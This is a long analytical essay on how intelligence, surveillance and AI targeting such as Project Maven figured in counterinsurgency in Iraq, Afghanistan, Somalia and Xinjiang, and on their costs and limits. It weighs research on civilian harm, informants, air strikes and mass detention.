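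Shapiro and Weidmann think tips explain more of the drop in violence than wiretaps do. Intercepts should help most against senior insurgents, whom US forces could attack anywhere, so they should reduce violence across a district but not especially around a new tower. Violence fell around individual towers, which suggests that residents were calling in what they saw. The drop was also largest in Sunni areas, where informing had been most dangerous. This evidence is indirect because the records of both tips and intercepts are classified, and wiretaps can also lead soldiers to insurgents near a new tower.

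### Why phones had the opposite effect in Africa

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, found that violence was more common in areas with mobile phone coverage. They divided Africa into 10,674 squares of 55 by 55 kilometres and compared phone coverage in 2007 with deadly conflict in 2008. An otherwise average square without a signal had about a 1 per cent chance of violence. Coverage raised this by half a percentage point in their basic model, and by nearly 3 points when they compared only squares within the same country. They argue that phones help rebel leaders supervise scattered fighters and time their attacks.

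To rule out the possibility that violence affects where companies build, Pierskalla and Hollenbach also predicted coverage from the quality of each country's regulation. The estimated effect then jumped to between 18 and 29 points. The simpler estimates are more plausible, because an effect that large is hard to believe when only 3.3 per cent of squares saw any violence. The jump suggests that well-regulated countries differ in other ways. Shapiro and Weidmann suspect that part of the link comes from reporting, since journalists hear of more killings where people have phones. Pierskalla and Hollenbach reply that the effect is weaker far from capitals, where poor reporting should have made it look stronger. Shapiro and Weidmann's own check suggested that reporting alone probably did not produce the whole result.

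The two studies also measure different things. The African one measures whether a place has any deadly violence, while the Iraqi one counts attacks in a war already under way. A tip reduces attacks only if somebody can act on it. The United States had patrols, aircraft and raiding parties in Iraq, while many African governments had no comparable force near the rebels. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, treat phones as helping both sides, so which side gains more depends on local conditions. This would explain why insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked phone networks while those in Iraq demanded better service. The evidence on how phones affect violence remains thin. Bailard (2015), who studied ethnic groups instead of map squares, found only mixed support for the two mechanisms she tested.

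Syria shows how a government can use communications when it has little interest in winning people over. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) argues that leaving the internet on allows a state to monitor its opponents and choose individual victims. Cutting it off hinders the opposition's organising but also deprives the state of information, so it kills more indiscriminately. In early results presented at a hackers' conference (Gohdes 2014), only about one in four killings was targeted even where the internet was fully accessible, and the share was lower where the government restricted it. Governments may also cut connections just before an offensive, which would produce the same pattern.

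### The raid cycle

The Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the most secret US commando units, turned information into raids faster than anyone else in Iraq. General Stanley McChrystal, who led it from 2003 to 2008, writes in his memoir *My Share of the Task* (2013) that his task force carried out 18 raids in Iraq in August 2004. Two years later it was doing 300 a month, or ten a night.

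The number of raids grew much more than the number of commandos, mostly because the time between one raid and the next shortened. At first, soldiers sent captured papers and phones to the rear, where they could lie unread for weeks. McChrystal put analysts from the intelligence agencies in the same hall as the raid planners. The resulting cycle had five steps: find, fix, finish, exploit and analyse. Intercepted calls or an informant pointed to a suspect. A drone followed him until the analysts were confident of his location, and a team then captured or killed him. Specialists copied his phone and documents that night and sent the files to translators as far away as the United States, while interrogators questioned any prisoners. If this produced another address, a second team could leave before dawn and before the suspect's friends knew he was missing.

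Biometrics helped to establish who the prisoners were. Soldiers recorded fingerprints, irises and faces at checkpoints, in prisons and on raids. After the battle of Fallujah in November 2004, residents had to submit to these scans before they could go home. Technicians could then match a detainee to a print on a captured bomb or to an earlier arrest under another name. By the time US troops left, the database covered about 3 million people, roughly one Iraqi in ten. It was good at exposing false names, but a clean record did not prove that a man was not an insurgent.

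Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose?* credits phone intercepts with a key role in leading US forces to Zarqawi, who died in an air strike in June 2006. Other accounts give more weight to a prisoner whom interrogators persuaded to name Zarqawi's spiritual adviser. A drone then followed the adviser to the house where Zarqawi was killed. So even the surveillance network's most famous success seems to have needed an informant.

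The task force's raids found the right homes and individuals only about half the time, according to two senior commanders cited by Dana Priest and William Arkin in the *Washington Post* in 2011. The commanders considered this a good rate. At 300 raids a month, it would mean about 150 raids on the wrong house or person. Such mistakes matter because insurgent attacks in Iraq rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them, according to earlier work by Luke Condra and Shapiro that Shaver and Shapiro (2017) recount. Van Wie reports that ground troops, rather than aircraft, caused 62 per cent of the incidents in which the government side killed or injured civilians.

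### What ended the violence of 2006 and 2007

The war got worse even as raids increased to 300 a month, which suggests that raids alone could not break the insurgency. In February 2006 bombers destroyed a major Shia shrine in Samarra, and Sunni and Shia militias began killing each other's civilians by the thousand. US military deaths peaked at 126 in May 2007, nine months after raids reached 300 a month. Deaths then fell abruptly. By December 2007, US military deaths were down to 23 a month, and civilian deaths had fallen from more than 1,700 in May to about 500.

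Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro tested the rival explanations in "Testing the Surge" (2012), using the US military's incident reports and interviews with 70 officers who had served across the country. In the "surge" of early 2007, President George W. Bush sent about 30,000 more troops. General David Petraeus, who had led the 101st in Mosul, now commanded all US forces in Iraq and moved many soldiers from large bases into small posts in the neighbourhoods. At about the same time, Sunni tribes and former insurgents turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, which had been killing their leaders and taking over their smuggling businesses. This movement, the Sunni Awakening, began around Ramadi in September 2006. The United States paid its members about $300 a month to guard their own districts as the Sons of Iraq, who eventually numbered about 100,000.

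Biddle and his co-authors concluded that neither the surge nor the Awakening would have been enough alone. Sunni groups had tried to change sides four times between 2004 and 2006, and al-Qaeda had crushed them because US troops were too few or too distant to protect them. The surge gave later defectors that protection. But in 24 of the 38 areas the researchers could test, violence fell faster after Sons of Iraq units formed than it had before. Without the Awakening, they estimate, violence would have fallen too slowly for the surge to succeed before the extra troops went home.

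They also rejected the claim that the killing stopped because militias had finished driving Sunnis and Shias out of mixed neighbourhoods. Much of the fighting had taken place in areas that were never mixed, and in Baghdad the front line moved on to new neighbourhoods.

The journalist Bob Woodward gave more of the credit to secret methods of finding and killing insurgents. The raids probably sped the decline, since defectors supplied names and the raiding teams could act on them the same night. But the timing is evidence against Woodward's view that these methods mattered most. The case for Biddle's account is good but not conclusive, because the officers had reason to credit a strategy they had carried out, and tribes may have changed sides first in places where al-Qaeda was already weakening.

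Phones also seem to have helped the Awakening, the local movement against the insurgents. In early 2007 a special operations unit helped the phone company restore service west of Fallujah for the first time in two years. A US Navy commander told Shapiro and Weidmann that the movement then passed on far more intelligence.

The final force was also much larger than the US contingent. By the end of 2007, it consisted of about 160,000 US troops, 440,000 Iraqi soldiers and police, and more than 70,000 Sons of Iraq, a total of about 24 per 1,000 inhabitants. It was not as good as its size suggests, because some Iraqi police units had taken part in sectarian killings.

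### What the occupation cost

The Congressional Research Service put US spending on the Iraq war at about $815 billion by 2014. The most expensive year was fiscal 2008, at $142 billion for an average of about 158,000 troops, or $900,000 each. That year's bill was more than four times the highest estimate the Congressional Budget Office had given in 2003, and it exceeded Iraq's economic output of about $130 billion. The US collected no taxes in Iraq, and oil revenue went to the Iraqi government. The main return was access and influence in the region, and Iran gained much of the influence.

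About 4,500 US military personnel died and 32,000 were wounded. Iraq Body Count, which tallies deaths from press and official reports and so misses unreported ones, recorded about 120,000 civilian deaths from violence between 2003 and 2011.

Domestic politics followed Mack's pattern at first. Opposition to the war helped the Democrats win both houses of Congress in November 2006, and Bush responded by sending more troops. In 2008 he signed an agreement with the Iraqi government to withdraw American troops by the end of 2011. Barack Obama considered leaving a few thousand behind, but Iraqi leaders would not grant them legal immunity through parliament. By then the United States had largely suppressed the insurgency, and few Americans were dying in Iraq. It left because neither its own public nor Iraq's leaders wanted it to stay.

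### The return as Islamic State

In June 2010 General Ray Odierno, by then the US commander in Iraq, said that his forces had killed or captured 34 of the 42 top leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq in about three months. John Brennan, who later directed the CIA, estimated that the group had only about 700 members left when US troops withdrew. Its new leader was Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. US forces had arrested him in 2004 and knew his identity, but they considered him a minor figure and released him after holding him for most of that year.

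The Iraqi government had promised the Sons of Iraq jobs in the security forces and ministries, but fewer than half got them. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki, a Shia, had prominent Sunni politicians arrested, and his troops broke up Sunni protest camps by force. Residents who had informed on al-Qaeda now had less reason to trust the state and less protection from revenge. The group assassinated Awakening leaders, freed hundreds of experienced fighters from prisons and used Syria, then in civil war, as a refuge. Continued US intelligence and pressure might well have slowed the group's recovery, but raids could not have restored the bargain that had made the Awakening possible.

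In June 2014 the group, by then called Islamic State, took Mosul with perhaps 1,500 fighters. Two Iraqi army divisions and the city's police had many times that number on their rolls, but most of them fled. The group soon held about a third of Iraq. US aircraft returned that August, and advisers followed. Iraqi soldiers needed nine months of street fighting to recapture Mosul, and by July 2017 much of its old city was rubble.

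## Air strikes without control of the ground in Afghanistan and Somalia

In Iraq, a tip or a captured address was useful because soldiers and Sunni militias were close enough to act on it and to protect informants. In Afghanistan, the United States continued air strikes after most of its soldiers had left, and in Somalia it has fought mostly from the air. Both wars therefore come closer than Iraq to what an occupier with armed machines and few soldiers might attempt.

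### Twenty years in Afghanistan

The United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001 because the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of the country, had sheltered al-Qaeda, which carried out the September 11 attacks. The Taliban government fell within about two months, and the United States and its NATO allies then backed a new Afghan government. The war was therefore not formally an occupation for most of its length, although the Taliban recruited by claiming that it was.

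The Taliban regrouped, partly in Pakistan, and by 2006 they were fighting across southern Afghanistan. President Obama raised the US force to about 100,000 in 2010. With some 40,000 allied troops and about 300,000 Afghan soldiers and police, that made roughly 15 troops and police per 1,000 inhabitants, far more than India had used in Punjab and somewhat less than Britain had used in Malaya. The real ratio was lower because the Afghan figure included nonexistent soldiers whose pay commanders collected.

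These troops had an enormous amount of information. In 2009 alone, US drones over Afghanistan and Iraq recorded about 24 years of video, far more than analysts could watch. In 2011 US forces in Afghanistan began using a platform from the software company Palantir that combined data such as fingerprints and weather patterns to help trace the makers of roadside bombs. The platform's records also showed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

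Afghan forces took over most of the fighting at the end of 2014, and about 10,000 US troops stayed to train them and fly air support. US aircraft released 947 bombs and missiles in 2015 and 7,362 in 2018. Over roughly the same period, the share of districts that the Afghan government controlled or influenced fell from 72 to 54 per cent, by the NATO mission's own count. The mission then stopped counting. The bombing did not reverse these losses, though it did not necessarily cause them, since commanders call for more strikes when their allies are retreating.

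The war killed 2,450 US service members, 66,000 Afghan troops and 48,000 Afghan civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *US-backed former Afghan government was ‘a white collar criminal enterprise’*. About 27 Afghan soldiers died for each American. The US military spent more than $800 billion on the war, or about 40 years of Afghanistan's economic output at its 2020 level. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated the total at $2.3 trillion by including interest, veterans' care and operations in Pakistan.

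The United States separately spent about $144.7 billion on reconstruction in Afghanistan between 2002 and mid-2021, according to the *Final Report* (2025) of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the auditor Congress created for that spending. This was more than the United States spent on rebuilding Europe under the Marshall Plan, adjusted for inflation. About $88 billion went on an Afghan military that collapsed in August 2021 (Washington Times, 2025), and a further $4.7 billion on a failed programme to build up local government (Responsible Statecraft, *20% of all US aid to Afghanistan was ‘wasted’*).

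SIGAR concluded that the effort failed partly because the United States chose corrupt allies and had no clear plan, as CBS News reports in *U.S. mission in Afghanistan was "two-decade long effort fraught with waste"*. Gene Aloise, the acting inspector general, told reporters that corruption "turned the population against the government" and weakened the army. SIGAR naturally emphasizes waste because it audits aid, but the way the United States left also mattered. In February 2020 President Trump agreed with the Taliban to withdraw, in talks that did not include the Afghan government. The foreign contractors who maintained the Afghan air force left with the troops. Between 6 and 15 August 2021 the Taliban took nearly every provincial capital and then Kabul, often because local commanders had negotiated their surrender.

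The Taliban killed only about 10 to 20 US soldiers a year between 2015 and 2019, and none in combat between the February 2020 agreement and the final evacuation. Air power and local troops had removed most of the political pressure that Mack thought would drive a great power out, and the United States left anyway. The low death toll probably prolonged the war by several years, but it did not give Washington a reason to stay. The territory brought in nothing, and the Afghan government could not survive without help.

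### How harm by each side changed villagers' support

Villagers had good reason not to tell a stranger which side they favoured, so Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, used an endorsement experiment, which measures support without asking about it directly. Early in 2011 their interviewers questioned 2,754 men in 204 villages across five provinces dominated by Pashtuns, the ethnic group from which the Taliban drew most of their fighters.

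Each man heard several policy proposals, such as a plan to reform the prisons, and said how much he liked them on a five-point scale. The interviewers assigned the men at random to three groups. One group heard only the proposals. Another heard that the Taliban supported them, and the rest heard that the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led foreign force, did. The estimate of support for the Taliban is then

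(average rating with the Taliban's endorsement) − (average rating with no endorsement)

and the same sum gives support for ISAF. If men rate a plan 3.5 when nobody endorses it and 3.2 when ISAF does, the only thing that can have lowered the rating, apart from chance, is ISAF's name.

Men who reported that ISAF had harmed them or their families supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban did not increase support for ISAF. Lyall and colleagues attribute this to group loyalty, because people tend to excuse violence by their own side and to see outsiders' violence as typical of them. In Iraq, by contrast, insurgent attacks fell after insurgents killed civilians, so the asymmetry may be stronger where the insurgents share the villagers' ethnicity and the soldiers don't.

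The experiment randomised the endorsements but could not randomise the harm, so villages that already favoured the Taliban may have seen more fighting with ISAF or been more willing to blame it. The sample also left out women and covered only the heart of the insurgency. Even so, the result implies that an outside power loses support and helps the insurgents when it harms civilians, and that it may gain no support when the insurgents harm them.

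Villagers' attitudes also helped to predict where insurgents later attacked. There was suggestive evidence that small amounts of aid to people whom ISAF had harmed reversed much, but not all, of the shift towards the Taliban. Delivering that aid requires knowing whom a strike has hurt, which is hard to learn from the air.

### What became of the biometric records

As in Iraq, US soldiers in Afghanistan collected people's biometrics with handheld scanners. The Pentagon hoped to enrol about 25 million people, some 80 per cent of the population, but by late 2011 it had records on only about 1.1 million. When more than 470 prisoners tunnelled out of Kandahar's main prison in April 2011, guards at checkpoints and border posts used earlier scans to recapture about 35 of them within days, but most of the others got away.

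The United States kept control of its own central database when it left. The Afghan government's databases stayed in Kabul, and the Taliban also captured some of the handheld scanners. *MIT Technology Review* reported in August 2021 that the payroll system for the Afghan army and police held about half a million records. The United States had paid for the system to expose soldiers who did not exist, but its records also identified real recruits, with details of their relatives and the names of the elders who had vouched for them.

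Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that the Taliban had taken control of biometric systems and had scanned the irises and fingerprints of some detainees. The United Nations mission counted at least 218 killings of former officials, soldiers and police in the Taliban's first two years back in power. Nobody has shown how many of the victims the databases helped to find, and in small communities the Taliban could ask the neighbours. Even so, anyone who considers working for an occupier must now weigh the risk that it will leave and its enemies will inherit the files. This makes it harder to find local recruits, on whom every large occupation has relied.

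### What Project Maven's software does

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to deal with drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. It uses computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Engineers train a neural network on recorded footage in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled each one, for instance as a person or a vehicle. The network adjusts its internal settings until its boxes and labels match the human ones. On a live feed, it marks whatever looks enough like its examples, and an analyst decides whether the mark is right. If the team makes the network more sensitive, it will find more people hiding under trees, but it will also mistake more bushes for people.

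According to Manson's account, as related in Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the team installed Maven in December 2017 at Baledogle, a base for US special forces in Somalia. The engineers had trained their first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The special forces thought the software was useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found it somewhat useful, and during one live raid it detected a person in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus. By the end of 2018 the military was using Maven at more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan.

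Better detection would still leave most of the identification problem unsolved, because Maven detected people and vehicles, and insurgents look like other people. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Islamic State leader, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but it did not identify the people inside. The ground commander called in helicopters, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the US broadcaster NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

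Supporters of Maven argue that it can save civilians. In August 2021 a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul after its operators had followed an aid worker's car for hours and mistaken him for a bomber. Maven played no part in the strike, and one member of its team later claimed that the ten would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. AI might have helped, since an Air Force investigation found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. But the operators' main mistake was misidentifying the driver. Target recommendation systems, such as those Israel has used in Gaza, are also used to judge who a person is.

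### Civilian harm before and after Maven

The British group Airwars, which compiles reports of civilian deaths in air strikes, has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi used its records to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the counts. The deaths per strike in the last row are calculated from those counts.

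| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. More strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes for about 19. The second figure is much less certain because one in seven of 64 strikes is only nine, so the change to one in five could easily be chance.

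The rules for strikes had also changed in March 2017, when President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the campaign, carried out 35 strikes in 2017, most of them before Maven arrived, while Airwars counted 19 for 2016, according to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*. The increase therefore began before the software was in use. The looser rules also covered nine months of the period before Maven, so comparing strikes before and after its arrival cannot separate the software's effect from that of the rule change.

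Other problems further weaken the comparison. The special forces had unplugged Maven for part of the "after" period, and the military keeps secret which strikes used it. The source of the strike records also changed, since the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, as Airwars notes in *US Forces in Somalia*.

The headline of Shabibi's version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is accurate but suggests more than these figures can support. Shabibi claims only that he found no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair challenge to people who promise that it will. The figures are not enough to establish that Maven killed more civilians, or to rule out that it prevented a few deaths while the looser rules caused many more.

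### What the US military says

Palantir, which built Maven's main software platform, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The article included no reply from the Pentagon. In 2020, AFRICOM maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child who died near El Buur in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). The military has since admitted a total of six deaths and 11 injuries, while Airwars has recorded as many as 170 deaths, according to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia*.

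Much of the gap comes from the standard of proof. AFRICOM accepts responsibility only if the evidence makes it more likely than not that a US strike caused the harm. It applied this standard in the town of Jamaame, where it carried out strikes on 14 and 15 November 2025. The Guardian (2026) reported that at least 12 civilians died there. AFRICOM replied that the information did not meet its standard, but did not say whether anyone had interviewed survivors or hospital staff, according to UA.News in *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. A UN-led monitoring network also recorded 12 civilian deaths around the town, but it dated them to 16 to 18 November and attributed them to both air strikes and ground fighting.

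Both methods are biased. An air force that judges strikes mainly from its own video will miss people under collapsed roofs. Local reports often come from areas controlled by insurgents, who have a strong incentive to report dead fighters as civilians. The number of civilians killed in Somalia is probably well above AFRICOM's total, but it is hard to say by how much. Military records may not show what role AI played in strikes either. After Airwars and The Independent investigated a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a student, a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI.

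### More strikes, but not more territory

AFRICOM carried out 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025, up from 10 in 2024, according to Army Times' *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year* (2026). The previous record was 63, in 2019. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that AFRICOM had announced at least 104 more by 1 December 2026. The true number may be higher, because Somali media have reported strikes in the north-east that AFRICOM denies. AFRICOM also stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, so outsiders have less to check.

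The main target is al-Shabaab, an affiliate of al-Qaeda. Somali forces took a good deal of territory from it in 2022 and 2023, but it has since retaken much of that land, and in 2025 it came within about 45 kilometres of Mogadishu, the capital. It runs its own courts across large rural areas of the south and centre. It collects an estimated $100 million to $150 million a year in taxes, while the government collects slightly more than $250 million, according to allAfrica's *Al-Shabab Remains Stronger Than Ever After Two Decades of Peacekeeping in Somalia*, which draws on reporting by *Foreign Policy*.

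The Somali government gives a more hopeful account. Its national security adviser said in October 2026 that it had liberated more than 55 per cent of the territory that militants once held, according to allAfrica's *Somalia Claims 55 Percent of Al-Shabaab Territory Liberated* (2026). Both accounts may be right, depending on which year the government counts from. The strikes may have helped to stop the advance on Mogadishu. General Dagvin Anderson, AFRICOM's commander, says that they put pressure on militants while Somali troops advance, as Dawan Africa reports in *AFRICOM says increased Somalia strikes driven by pressure on militants* (2026).

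Air strikes seem to gain ground only where soldiers can follow them. In March 2026 Somali troops, with Ugandan and other support, announced that they had recaptured two towns in Lower Shabelle, a region near the capital. Uganda and Ethiopia together have perhaps 16,000 to 18,000 soldiers in Somalia, based on estimates in The Standard's *Is 'bilateralisation' of the war on Al-Shabaab improving security?*, or fewer than one per 1,000 inhabitants. Where soldiers can't follow, a drone can kill al-Shabaab's tax collector, but the group appoints another. Drones can't collect taxes, settle land disputes or guard villagers who inform on the group, so villagers keep quiet.

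The United States coordinates its strikes in Somalia with the federal government, according to AFRICOM's *U.S. Forces Conduct Strikes Targeting al-Shabaab* (2026), and is not occupying the country or trying to rule it. An occupier would have a harder task in at least one respect, because Somalis who dislike al-Shabaab can treat US aircraft as support for their own government, and people under occupation would have no such government. Even in Somalia, Ethiopia's 2006 invasion and the US strikes that followed helped al-Shabaab present itself as a resistance movement against foreigners, according to Jethro Norman of the Danish Institute for International Studies.

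The campaign in Somalia puts little strain on the United States. Few Americans die, the US media seldom cover the war, and the strikes have continued on and off since 2007 under five administrations, so al-Shabaab has almost no way to make them politically painful. But al-Shabaab has kept the income and obedience that an occupier would want. A power might accept this for decades if it only wanted to stop its enemies from gathering, but it would get very little in taxes, minerals or labour.

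An AI-dominant power could also do far more from the air than the United States has done in Somalia. Even in the record year of 2025, AFRICOM launched only about one strike every three days over a country larger than France, and no one has tried to keep an armed drone over every Somali village.

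## Predictive policing and mass detention in Xinjiang

China's approach in Xinjiang, its far north-western region, was almost the reverse of US policy in Somalia. The government put police posts a few hundred metres apart in the cities, linked cameras, phones and identity cards to one computer platform, and detained hundreds of thousands of people. Before 2017, attacks by militants from the region's Uyghur minority sometimes killed dozens of people at a time. Hardly any have come to light since. No other recent case better supports the view that surveillance can end armed resistance. The state has also kept what it values in the territory, including oil, gas, coal and most of China's cotton.

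The Chinese government rejects the word "occupation" because it regards Xinjiang as an inseparable part of China, and other states recognise the region as Chinese territory. Many Uyghur exiles call it East Turkistan and consider it occupied. Whichever view is right, the police, like an occupier, had to find a few violent opponents among some 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, whose languages and religion differ from those of China's Han majority. A foreign occupier would probably find this harder. About two in five of Xinjiang's residents are Han, and militants cannot hope to outlast Beijing, which does not intend to leave.

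### The attacks from 2009 to 2017

In July 2009, Uyghur protests in Urumqi, the regional capital, turned into riots and attacks on Han residents. Local forces lost control. Order returned only after Beijing airlifted in nearly 30,000 armed and special police from 31 cities, according to Zenz (2018), congressional testimony by the German researcher Adrian Zenz that reproduces part of a paper he wrote with James Leibold. These were the best-known attacks of the following years, with official death counts:

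| Date | Place | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | Urumqi riots | 197 |
| October 2013 | Car attack, Tiananmen Square, Beijing | 5, including 3 attackers |
| March 2014 | Stabbings, Kunming railway station | 31 victims |
| May 2014 | Market bombing, Urumqi | 39 victims |
| July 2014 | Clashes in Yarkand county | 96, including 59 whom officials called attackers |
| September 2015 | Coal mine, Aksu prefecture | 16 |

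In December 2016, attackers drove into a Communist Party compound in Karakax county and set off a bomb. In February 2017, three men with knives killed five people in Pishan county.

The true toll may be much higher. Exile groups reported many more deaths in Yarkand, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* puts deaths in clashes since 2009 in the thousands. The government controls the information, so outsiders cannot verify the toll. The militant Turkistan Islamic Party claimed responsibility for the Beijing attack and a bombing in Urumqi, but researchers disagree about how strong it was. Even if the higher counts are right, the movement was far weaker than the insurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan. It held no territory, had no state sponsor and fought mostly with knives, vehicles and home-made bombs.

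President Xi Jinping responded to the attacks of 2013 and 2014 by calling for "nets spread from the earth to the sky" to catch terrorists (Zenz 2018).

### How the platform flags people

Police and other officials use a phone app to send information to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform and receive instructions from it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired a Berlin security company to take its code apart. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes what the platform does, as inferred from the app's forms, menus and code. The investigators had no password, so they never saw the central system or a real person's file.

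The platform links the data it collects to each person's national identity card number. Officials enter details such as height, blood type, car colour and contacts abroad. More data comes from cameras, petrol stations, electricity records, parcel deliveries and checkpoints. Some checkpoints have "data doors" that secretly read the identifying numbers of people's phones.

Much of the platform seems to run on simple rules of the form "if a, then b". Officers are supposed to investigate if the person buying petrol is not the registered owner of the car, if a household's electricity use is unusual, or if a phone drops off the network. The app also lists 36 types of people singled out for special attention, including unofficial imams, people who have given up their smartphones, people who collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm" and people who seldom use their front door. The list includes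 people who know how to weld and make explosives, but most of the entries have no clear connection to violence. Officers must also record whether a person uses any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp.

Officers receive each alert as an "investigative mission". For an alert about electricity use, the officer sees the meter readings and dates, asks about them, and picks an explanation from a menu that includes new appliances, renovation and "no explanation". The officer then decides whether the police should investigate further. When the platform recognises someone at a checkpoint, it can instruct officers to collect more information, hold the person for questioning or make an immediate arrest.

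A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at a shopping mall soon after his release from a detention centre. Police advised him to avoid public places, and after a second alarm he stayed at home for weeks. Another man was sent to a camp after police found WhatsApp on his phone, although his wife had sent a receipt to show that the phone was new. The couple said the app had come with it.

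Police could also use one person's phone to find another suspect. *Preventative Policing as Community Detention in Northwest China* describes a Kazakh woman whom police detained in Urumqi in May 2017. Her phone showed that she knew Gulbahar Jelilova, a Uyghur woman in Kazakhstan. Wanting to please her interrogators, she phoned Jelilova, who then travelled to Urumqi and spent more than a year in detention. US commandos in Iraq had used captured phones in a similar way, but they were looking for members of an armed group.

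### The people behind the platform

Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. In his first 12 months, the region advertised 100,680 security jobs, compared with 64,505 over the previous decade. About 86 per cent of the new posts were for assistant police, who patrolled, checked identity cards and searched phones. Zenz and Leibold (2017) connect most of these jobs with some 7,500 "convenience police stations", which stood every 300 to 500 metres in the centres of Urumqi and Kashgar. At 12 assistants each, the stations would have needed 90,000 people, roughly the number of assistant posts advertised.

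Many of the police recruits were Uyghurs or members of other minorities. Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, found that the job adverts offered high pay to applicants with little education. The jobs made people from the population the state suspected depend on it for their income, and gave the police staff who spoke the local languages.

Software could not yet do much of the work of policing Xinjiang. Urumqi had more than 160,000 security cameras by 2016 and 1,000 staff to monitor them around the clock. If the staff worked in three shifts, each person on duty would have had about 480 cameras to watch. The city also had an estimated 86,000 people, including volunteers, patrolling 6,281 small zones. In 2018 Zenz concluded that officials were overstating what digital policing could do.

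Xinjiang does not publish its police numbers. Zenz and Leibold estimated them by assuming that the region filled three-quarters of the police jobs it advertised and lost 3 per cent of its officers a year. Their figures start from the government's own job adverts, although Beijing accuses Zenz of fabricating his research. The Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, notes in a briefing (UHRP 2023) that their total omits the People's Armed Police, a national paramilitary force, and the police of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state body that runs farms and towns.

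Zenz and Leibold cite a BBC report of 70,000 armed police in 2013 and anecdotal accounts of 200,000. Since 2014 the authorities have also sent 200,000 officials to visit households and enter what they learn into apps. Later, officials had to stay in Muslim families' homes. Adding these groups one at a time gives a range of force ratios:

| Who counts | Total | Per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Police, 2017 estimate | 113,000 | 4.8 |
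| With 70,000 armed police | 183,000 | 7.7 |
| With 200,000 armed police instead | 313,000 | 13.2 |
| With 200,000 home visitors as well | 513,000 | 21.7 |

The figures come from different years, but Xinjiang probably had more police and paramilitaries per inhabitant than India used in Punjab, where the ratio was 5.7 per 1,000. If home visitors are included, although they are not soldiers, Xinjiang's ratio passes the 20 per 1,000 that planners took from campaigns such as Malaya. Those campaigns faced much stronger armed movements without a predictive policing platform. If software had replaced people in Xinjiang, the ratio should have been lower. However, Beijing may have deployed far more people than it needed, which would weaken this inference.

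### Who went to the camps

Mass detention began in 2017. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates of up to one million people in "political education" camps, or about one in 13 of the region's Turkic Muslims. Hackers passed police files to researchers, and the BBC and other outlets reported on them in 2022. The files show that more than 12 per cent of adults in one county were in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018. According to Zenz's *Xinjiang Police Files*, they also describe camp guards with assault weapons and officials who wanted guards to open fire on anyone escaping. Beijing calls the camps vocational training centres.

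The platform identified many of the detainees. According to a leaked government bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed 706 in criminal detention. Human Rights Watch later examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. Terrorism or extremism was the stated reason for only about one in ten.

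Even a much better system would have flagged mostly harmless people. Suppose that 1,000 of the 13 million were planning violence, and that software identified 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 5 per cent of everyone else. It would list 900 plotters and about 650,000 other people, so roughly one listed person in 720 would be a plotter. A government that wanted to detain only the plotters would need to investigate each name. The authorities in Xinjiang could detain most of the people listed, and an official slogan urged them to take everyone "who ought to be taken".

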